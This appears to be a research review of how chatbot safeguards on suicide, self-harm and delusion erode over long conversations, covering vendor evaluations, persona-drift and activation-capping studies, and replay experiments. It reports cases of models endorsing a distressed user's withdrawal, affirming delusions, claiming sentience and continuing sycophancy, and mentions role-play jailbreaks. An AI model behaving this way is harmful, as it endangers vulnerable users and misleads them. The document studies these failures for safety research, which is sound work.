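Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation to consider and for how long. Ordinary memory can influence any chat, but a summary is meant to be used in very few. Summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to other people, so a growing delusion or an increasingly exclusive attachment to ChatGPT would not prompt one unless one of those dangers was also present.

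OpenAI reported how much more often the updated system gave the intended safe response in its internal tests. The results across separate conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The announcement contains no rates from before or after the update, but simple arithmetic sets a ceiling on the earlier ones, since no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time:

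| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Separate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

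On either reading, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm until that spring. OpenAI had already claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations, though on a different test. The safe-response rate after the update is much less certain, because a relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

OpenAI's earlier statements show why the missing rates matter. In August 2025 it wrote that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Two months later, it reported that the August version of GPT-5 had responded acceptably in 27% of cases in OpenAI's new test covering delusion, psychosis and mania. Both may well be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail most hard cases.

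OpenAI did not publish the rates from the May tests, and they would not describe ordinary use because the cases were hard by design. OpenAI ran the tests internally, and outsiders cannot repeat them. The tests measure whether a model detects that early messages change the meaning of a later one. The fault OpenAI had admitted in August 2025, shown in the hotline example, is different: the danger is plain, but the model responds to it worse than it did earlier. A model could become much better at detecting faint signs of danger and still respond badly after 400 messages of open despair.

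OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, but did not state who or what gave the ratings. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had small inaccuracies, or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect. A user with a badly wrong summary may meet unexplained caution because of something he never wrote. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, so such errors may do little harm in practice. But that result is an average over ordinary chats, and it could hide harm to users with a false summary, who would be a tiny fraction of the total.

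### Scores in simulated long conversations

OpenAI's system cards of 2026 do contain absolute scores for extended conversations. Earlier tests gave the model a fixed transcript and graded its next reply. In the newer tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so that every conversation takes its own course, and OpenAI grades every reply. The score is the share of the model's messages that break no safety rule. The self-harm scores from the May card and from the August one, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), are:

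| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 91.1% |

GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell almost 11 points between the two cards, putting it behind GPT-5.5 Instant, which it had narrowly beaten in May. OpenAI cautions that its tests, graders and models change over time, so only scores within one column are comparable. Progress is uneven even within a column. The May update, which may or may not include the changes announced on 14 May, raised the score on this test by little more than a point. The June update raised it much further, but more than half of that gain was lost in GPT-5.6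 Sol.

OpenAI calls that loss statistically significant. But it did not see more undesired replies when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, while ordinary users may rarely press a model as hard. Another is that undesired replies are so rare in real use that a trial would miss a moderate increase. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that such trials were relatively small and had wide margins of error.

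The newer tests seem to catch failures that the older ones miss. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which grades only the final reply, GPT-5.6 Sol and the June update scored almost the same, at 93.4% and 93.7%. A gap of almost seven points appeared only when the test let the conversation develop.

Because the score is a rate per message, it leaves out the exposure effect. If failures are independent, the June update's rate of 3.3% means that 29% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one reply that breaks a rule. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.9%, 65% would. The scores also can't show whether safeguards erode during a conversation, because OpenAI averages early and late replies together. OpenAI must have a grade for every reply, so it could plot the failure rate by position in the conversation without running new tests.

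In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection to the grading, that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure only whether a reply violated the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply that ignores someone's distress and cheerfully answers their question might not break any rule, depending on how the policy is written.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Sol is a weak baseline, at least for self-harm, because its August version had done worse than the model it replaced. Astra may not be better than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also reported significant gains on conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, including in tests that used safety signals from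 other conversations.

### Anthropic's tests of recovery

Anthropic published its main results on this subject in late 2025, in a post on how Claude handles suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. It ran the suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so they measure only the safeguards trained into the model. The tests used single messages that express a clear risk, multi-turn scenarios of varying severity, and real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, which the model had to continue from the middle.

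| Appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenario | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Replayed transcript | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Scores drop from the first row to the second, especially for Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three models. Some of this drop must come from changes in the marking rather than from erosion over a longer conversation, but the results don't show how much. In the multi-turn scenarios, Anthropic also requires a model to ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, and the model can lose marks for refusing too much. The three models are within two points of each other on single messages but 30 points apart on the multi-turn scenarios, so a nearly perfect score on single messages does not predict how a model will do in longer conversations.

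The transcripts came from older Claude models, which had sometimes replied badly. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to respond differently. Opus 4.5 still did slightly better on these transcripts than in the multi-turn scenarios. Bad replies earlier in a conversation therefore do not necessarily make a model perform worse, at least on suicide and self-harm, where the correct response is relatively well defined.

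Sycophancy was much harder to correct. When Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges, the same three models had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. So a model that seldom becomes sycophantic on its own may still continue sycophancy that is already in the conversation. This matters for people who began long chats with an older model, if the product lets a newer one take over. The 10% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, and some may have needed little correction.

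Anthropic attributes the difference between its models to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. If this is right, the low figure for Opus 4.5 results partly from a product decision.

Claude's website has another safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's consistency. A classifier scans the conversation, and if it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, the site displays a banner with helplines. Anthropic also describes this detection in its written protocol, where it covers fiction and users worried about someone else. Because the site, not Claude, adds the banner, a sycophantic conversation shouldn't stop it from appearing, though the classifier can still miss a risk. The user can also ignore the banner, particularly if Claude's reply beneath it is more inviting.

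Newer models have not always done better. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and wrote that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with them. Those changes apply only to claude.ai, so another company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model would have to write its own instructions, or its users would get the weaker behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on user well-being and over multiple turns, although its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

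## Why a longer conversation could weaken trained behaviour

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that safety training can degrade as an exchange grows, but it did not explain why. At least six explanations are possible, and several could apply to the same conversation. Three have some causal evidence, meaning that researchers changed the supposed cause and the model's behaviour changed with it: the opening instructions lose influence, the model imitates its own earlier replies, or it drifts out of its assistant character. Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic, coding and role-play, and very little from conversations about suicide. The evidence for the other three is indirect. They are that safety training uses mostly short exchanges, that training on human approval rewards agreement, and that filters judge one message at a time. (Stored memory could carry any of these effects into a new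 chat, and a user who adapts to the chatbot could amplify them.)

### Training on short exchanges

If most safety examples consist of one request and one reply, a model learns to handle dangerous messages that come at the start of a conversation. The same message after 300 others is less familiar, and models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, attribute chatbots' instability to developers training models on single rounds of human feedback and then releasing them into open-ended dialogue. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, suggest training on whole conversations as a remedy. Neither group trained a model that way to test whether its behaviour was more stable.

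If this explanation is right, the length of a conversation weakens safeguards by itself, whatever the conversation is about. Two hours of help with spreadsheets should weaken the chatbot's response to a crisis about as much as two hours of confiding in it, and safety training on long conversations should fix the problem.

Some results count against the idea that length alone weakens trained behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had a long real coding session in their context with the same models after meaningless filler of equal length. In 17 of 23 models, the usual assistant style was noticeably weaker after the real session, so length alone did not explain the difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that very large models still did simple sums almost perfectly after 100 turns if their earlier answers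 had been right. But neither experiment tested how models respond to a user in crisis, and a developer's training could cover long technical sessions well but long emotional ones poorly.

### Opening instructions that lose influence

Some of a product's rules are in the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. As the conversation grows, these rules make up a shrinking share of the context.

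In their 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts. They might tell one copy to always reply in French. In each of eight rounds, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and used software to check whether the answer was in French. In a set of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, gradually stopped following its own instructions as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

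The suspected cause is that the model gives less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier piece of text has when the model generates the next one. If a model spread its attention evenly, the system prompt's share would shrink smoothly with every added word. In one part of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, that share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. In Li and colleagues' simplified mathematical account, the model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the user's words bring in material that is further away.

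To test the idea, the researchers raised π, the share of attention on the system prompt, to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and reduced the attention on everything else to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The extra attention made the model follow its prompt better but lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. This does not show that the model had been following its prompt less because it lost attention, since extra attention might help at any stage. Raising the share helped most early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt worked better in later rounds.

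*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of putting a persona's instructions back into the context while a model played a student. All five slowed the model's drift from the persona, but none stopped it. Reminders about the specific behaviour that had slipped were associated with the largest improvement.

Fading instructions probably matter less for the basic crisis response, which developers train into the model itself, than for safeguards that exist only as instructions, such as those Anthropic added to the claude.ai system prompt in 2026. If fading instructions were the only cause, repeating the rules late in a conversation would restore the safeguard, and a model without a system prompt would show no weakening.

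### Imitation of earlier replies

A few worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a format without any further training. The model's own earlier replies can work in the same way. If one reply departs from the model's trained behaviour, it becomes an example for later replies, which makes another departure more likely.

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that is easy to check. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right at the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were error-free after 15 turns. The exposure effect alone would produce such a fall, but the error rate per turn also rose, which is erosion.

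The researchers then edited the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model became, even though the conversation stayed the same length. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, handled long conversations well but still did worse after a history of mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

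Reasoning would probably not protect safeguards as well, because a model can work out a sum from scratch but has to take the tone of a relationship from the conversation. When Moore and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to reason more, its rate of delusional replies to real users' chat logs fell by 2.6 percentage points, a change they could not distinguish from zero.

A second experiment covers more varied tasks and newer commercial models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users reveal tasks such as coding and database queries piece by piece, then replayed the users' messages with all the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the word to match the length of each original reply gave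 nearly the same improvement as using it once (0.068 compared with 0.069), so shorter context did not explain the gain.

The average effect was small, but removing the earlier replies had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a simple pass or fail, it turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures. Scores on coding tasks and DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell, so earlier replies can also contain work that the model needs. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task in a single message. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of this may be due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the most effective replacements, only 43 had an effect in the same direction in all three runs.

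Huang and colleagues found a similar carry-over in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for another method instead. The model copied a setting from its first answer that did not belong in the new code, but it wrote the code correctly when that answer was left out of the context. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved or improved the quality of the next reply, including for GPT-5.2. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse.

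None of these tasks involves a safeguard. If imitation weakens safeguards too, correcting the chatbot's earlier lapses should improve its next reply, even if the user's messages and the conversation's length stay the same. Anthropic's results suggest that the effect of imitation depends on the kind of lapse. Claude Opus 4.5 usually recovered from older models' replies about suicide and self-harm, but rarely from possibly sycophantic ones. Imitation is unlikely to be the only cause, since length still affected delusional and relational replies in *DelusionEval* after Moore and colleagues controlled for earlier replies of the same kind.

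### Agreement learned from human approval

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree even when it shouldn't. A long conversation contains more of the user's opinions, hopes and objections, which gives the model more to agree with.

OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update, which was trained on thumbs-up ratings, is good evidence for the first half of this explanation, but it does not show that the tendency grows during a conversation.

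*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models respond as suggestions accumulate. Each model chose between two answers to a medical question, then was offered one more wrong answer in each turn. Most models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once. They did even worse when the right choice was "none of the above", the closest thing in this experiment to a refusal. On difficult cases from a medical journal, presenting the options gradually lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points when it had to defend a correct diagnosis, but by 29.5 points when it had to keep rejecting wrong ones. After rejecting the first suggestion, some models switched to the second almost as often when it was wrong as when it was correct, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

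However, the measure counts a conversation as failed from the first wrong switch onwards. A model with a constant 10% chance of giving in to each suggestion would get through three suggestions without failing only 73% of the time. The results therefore show that conversations fail much more often as suggestions accumulate, but not necessarily that the model becomes more likely to give in to each one. Guo and colleagues also did not vary how the models had learned from approval, so they cannot say whether that training was responsible.

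A better test would give the same model equally long conversations with a user who expresses strong views and one who expresses none. If a learned tendency to agree is the cause, the safeguard should weaken mainly with the opinionated user, and less in models trained less on approval. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course in possibly sycophantic conversations far more often than Opus 4.5. This weakly supports the second prediction, though the two models also differ in other ways.

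### Drift out of the assistant character

A model that has only learned to continue text can write as many different characters. Further training makes a helpful and harmless assistant the default. Persona drift is a shift from that character to another, such as a soulmate or a prophet. If the safeguards partly belong to the assistant character, a model that drifts away from it may lose them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for persona drift inside three open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they used five versions of the instruction and 240 questions, giving 1,200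 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that were, which gave one list of averages per role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The Assistant Axis *v* is the difference between them:

*v* = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations over all fully played roles)

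It is the direction from the average role to the assistant in the space of possible activations. In all three models, a separate analysis found that the direction along which the roles differed most was similar to this one. The reviewer and analyst roles were near the assistant's end, and the bard and ghost roles were near the other.

To place a reply on the axis, Lu and colleagues averaged its activations into a single list *h*. They then multiplied *h* and *v* number by number and added up the results to get the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. A high value means the model is close to its assistant character. The values for successive replies show how that closeness changes during a conversation.

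Simulated users held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models had no system prompt, so fading instructions can't explain the results, and the users were not trying to break any safeguards. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. The messages that moved the models furthest disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences or asked for writing in a particular voice. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models within their normal range.

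This drift may not accumulate from one reply to the next. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Some of the higher figure probably reflects the difference between messages about coding and messages about feelings. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before. If they are right, long conversations are riskier largely because users confide more as they go on, and a distressing first message could move a model almost as far.

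Leaving the assistant character isn't dangerous in itself. When researchers gave a model a role and then asked a harmful question, it gave harmful answers more often the further it had moved from the assistant character (correlation 0.39–0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

The causal test was to stop the model from moving too far. Lu and colleagues set a floor *τ* for the projection and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

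*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* has length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2*v* and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 8, nothing changes. The researchers applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a floor close to the assistant's average position. On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings from many for their performance on these same tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

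The 60% figure also applies only to deliberate jailbreaks. For conversations that go wrong without one, the study has a handful of examples, in which a person or another model played the user. In one, a user became attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally spoke of leaving the world behind, which Llama endorsed. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the floor in place, Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI that they were not losing touch with reality, but it responded more cautiously with the floor in place. These replays are the most direct causal evidence that any of the six explanations accounts for the failures discussed here, but there are too few of them to show how often the method would work.

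Real users' chat logs are also consistent with persona drift. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. However, people may talk for longer because the chatbot has become romantic.

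### One conversation under three explanations

Suppose a woman spends an evening with a chatbot. She starts with questions about a spreadsheet, then mentions a break-up and how lonely she is. At message 40 the chatbot tells her that it understands her better than her friends do, and it keeps saying similar things. At message 59 she writes that she can't see a reason to go on. The chatbot replies that she will always have it to talk to, and doesn't mention anyone else.

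Sending her last message in a new chat would probably produce a better reply, but short training, imitation and persona drift all predict that. The same would be true of the test suggested earlier for Alice Carrier's message, which could show that the history mattered but not why. More selective changes would separate the explanations:

| Change before the final reply | Short safety training | Imitation of earlier replies | Persona drift |
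|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first 58 messages with equally long spreadsheet help | Reply stays weak | Reply improves | Reply improves, unless her last message alone causes the drift |
| Rewrite the chatbot's replies from message 40 on, at the same length, so that they encourage her to see her friends | Reply stays weak | Reply improves | Little change, if her own messages cause the drift |
| Leave the text alone and keep the activations near the assistant's normal range | Little change | Little change | Reply improves |

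The results might not point to a single cause, because the causes can combine. Her disclosures could move the model out of character in its reply at message 40, and its later replies could then imitate that reply. In that case, rewriting the replies and correcting the activations would each help.

### Filters that judge one message at a time

A filter that scores each message separately can miss a danger that only shows across several messages. Suppose a filter acts on any message with a risk score above 0.8, and a user sends ten messages about sleeping badly, giving things away and saying goodbye, each with a score of 0.3. The filter does nothing, though a person who read all ten would be worried. This isn't erosion in the strict sense, because the filter handles message 200 as well as it handled message 1.

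The public evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. The models that Peart and colleagues tested had trouble with scattered signs of distress even with the whole conversation in their context, and a filter that checks only one message has even less information. The Raine case suggests a different problem. If the family's lawyers are right about the hundreds of flags, OpenAI's classifier detected much of the danger from individual messages, and the failure was in how the product responded to those flags.

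If safeguards weaken because the filter scores each message separately, the same filter should catch the pattern when it receives all the messages together. The model's own replies should also show no decline when researchers test it without the filter.

### From open models to commercial products

Some of these patterns also appear in commercial models. In the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, all five models did worse when they received a task in pieces. Scores fell least for GPT-5.6 Luna, by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most for the open-weight Qwen3-14B, by 0.224. Removing earlier replies helped Luna, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o on average, so small open models are not the only ones influenced by their own replies.

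The evidence on character is more ambiguous. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations by interrupting a recorded coding session at 12 points with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python. But the change was often present at the first point they measured and did not grow steadily over the session. A short reminder exchange restored the usual style in nearly all the models they tried it on, and placebo versions suggested that an interruption alone might be enough. Naming a favourite language is also very different from encouraging someone's isolation.

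It is harder to establish whether commercial models drift along an internal axis like the one in Llama, because outsiders cannot see the models' activations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three models they studied was at the frontier or was using step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may not prevent the problem, though. Moore and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, frequently justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. Several of the Assistant Axis researchers are at Anthropic, which could make the same measurements on Claude.

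## Experiments that vary the length of a conversation

Two studies from 2026 tested whether safeguards weaken by sending chatbots the same messages after shorter and longer conversations about delusions. One found that a recent model's safeguards weakened as the conversation grew, while the other found that two of its five models responded more safely after longer conversations. In most other tests of long conversations, the user's messages become more serious over time, which makes it much harder to tell whether length caused a late failure.

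### Adding earlier messages to real conversations

DelusionEval is the more realistic of the two, because it replays the logs of 18 real users. Moore and colleagues divided the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Five of the behaviours are sycophantic, such as attributing grand significance to a user's ideas. Four are delusional, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, and three are relational, such as declaring romantic interest. Of the other four, two facilitate harm to the user or someone else and two discourage it.

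Each user message in an excerpt is one test, and GPT-5.1 scores the tested model's reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being studied. Each new test uses the original log as the history, so the tested model's earlier replies are never included.

To vary the length, the researchers put up to 400 earlier messages from the same log before the excerpt and kept the user's final message the same. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of tests with only the excerpt and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

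The abstract doesn't name the model behind these two figures, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of the main tests. On the project's website, Moore and colleagues also name GPT-5.4 when describing the effects of length. GPT-5.4 is the only model they ran more than once, so nobody knows whether the others would change in the same way.

A failure here means the reply did not discourage self-harm, which is much less serious than encouraging it. Some of these failures may not be bad replies, since the judge scored the response to every user message in the excerpt, and some messages may not have called for discouragement. In the main tests, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm. The crisis response weakened as conversations got longer, while the safeguard against giving harmful help had almost no failures to begin with.

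### Length or earlier bad replies

The extra messages include more of the original chatbot's bad replies, which the new model could imitate. To separate this from the effect of length, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each group of behaviours:

*y* = *α* + *β*<sub>d</sub> · (*N*/100) + *β*<sub>p</sub> · (*p*/0.1) + *ε*

Here *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. *α* is a constant, and *ε* covers everything else. The coefficient *β*<sub>d</sub> estimates how much the chance of the behaviour changes with 100 more messages if *p* stays the same.

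Each 100 added messages is estimated to increase relational behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and to reduce discouragement of harm by about 4. There is no clear effect on facilitating harm or on sycophancy.

The two results without a clear effect are weak evidence that those behaviours hold steady. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of the main tests, so any change would be hard to detect. The sycophancy group includes ordinary encouragement. For example, when GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated a user on being sober for 30 days, the judge gave it the maximum score for "positive affirmation". There is no reason to expect less of this encouragement as a conversation grows, so including it in the measure could hide a rise in harmful flattery.

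Moore and colleagues conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the accumulated replies. However, their control for those replies is limited because *p* is the share of earlier replies that showed the same behaviour, not the number. Suppose half of the chatbot's earlier replies were delusional. If that share stayed the same, another 100 messages would add about 50 replies, 25 of them delusional. The model would have 25 more bad examples to imitate, but the regression would count their effect as an effect of length. The control also ignores earlier replies that showed a different bad behaviour. Imitation may therefore explain more of the weakening than the coefficients suggest.

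The added messages also came from the same troubled conversations, and the experiment didn't test an equal number of neutral messages, so it can't show what effect 350 messages of help with a spreadsheet would have.

Another weakness of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is that the two percentages describe partly different conversations. The researchers dropped excerpts with fewer than 350 earlier messages from the longer condition, although the self-harm tests had only 40 excerpts from six people to begin with. To deal with the mismatch, Moore and colleagues also plotted results for a constant set of excerpts, but only for delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, not for self-harm.

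The judge is also imperfect, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate. The main text gives a Cohen's κ of 0.566 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but an appendix gives 0.509 for GPT-5.1, the judge the researchers actually used. Random errors by the judge would mostly make the difference between short and long histories harder to detect. A more serious possibility is that the judge's marking changed with length, because it read the same history as the model it was judging.

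### How much newer models improved

GPT-5.4 handled these conversations far better than GPT-4o, which had produced most of them. The fairest comparison is between the two models' new replies to the same excerpts, with no added messages:

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
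| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

The original replies make a poor baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which these behaviours were obvious. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it showed much less of the four harmful kinds of behaviour. Moore and colleagues add that the replay leaves out the real product's system prompt and memory, which may have made the original replies worse. If so, the test underestimates how often such replies occur in actual use. The selection probably also makes GPT-5.4's advantage over GPT-4o look slightly larger than it is, because GPT-4o had already failed in many of the excerpts.

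Even so, the improvement is larger than the measured effect of length. GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm in 70.0% of tests with no added history, while GPT-5.4 failed in 41.1% with 350 added messages. At least in this respect, a user late in a long conversation with GPT-5.4 was probably better protected than a user early in a conversation with GPT-4o.

GPT-5.4 was not safe in every such conversation. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 said that the user had made it feel "what it means to be the one who is reset". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini answered the same message by saying that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense.

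Not every newer or larger model did well. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62.3% of the relevant tests, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged self-harm in 47.4% of the relevant tests, slightly less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Models that rarely endorse delusions don't always respond well in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions even less often than GPT-5.4, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of tests.

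### Two models that became safer

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that a longer conversation history does not make all language models less safe, so the erosion of safeguards is not a general property of these models. One of the researchers spent 116 turns on ChatGPT playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, then running GPT-5.0 Instant, went along with him. By the end it had adopted the name Anima, claimed an emerging consciousness and was helping him keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

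The researchers then gave five other models no history, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by the same test message. They used 12 such messages at every length. In one, Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he plans to hide his beliefs from his clinician. People with psychology training rated each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring him to outside help. They didn't know which model had written the reply, but they did know how much history it had. The averages were:

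| Model | Risk score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 → 1.50 → 2.12 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 with no history, 2.08 with all of it | 0.64 overall, no clear change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 overall, no clear change | 0.33 overall, no clear change |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.33 with no history, 0.04 after 50 turns | 1.71 with no history, 2.71 after 50 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 overall, no clear change | 1.96 → 2.79 → 2.47 |

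GPT-4o's decline is easy to recognise in its answers about its own consciousness. With no history it denied having any emotions, but with all 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". Grok was risky from the start, so it had little safety to lose. (Its rise in risk narrowly missed statistical significance, at *p* = 0.052.)

Gemini often gave Lee protective advice without disputing his delusion. After 50 turns it urged him to keep taking his medication on the grounds that the medication would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. Such advice may work for a while, but it could fail as soon as Lee decides that the simulation has different rules. When the researchers later revealed that the conversation was a test and asked directly about the earlier replies, Gemini accurately described how those replies had reinforced his delusions, an ability it hadn't used while answering him.

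GPT-5.2, by contrast, became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. When Lee asked for ways to test the simulation with no prior history, it rejected the idea but still suggested some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused to design experiments and explained that his interpretations were becoming fixed, which could put him at risk. With the full history, it also apologised for having continued metaphors that now felt real to him. GPT-5.2 had not written those earlier replies, but the API presents them as its own. Taking responsibility for them let it change its approach without blaming Lee.

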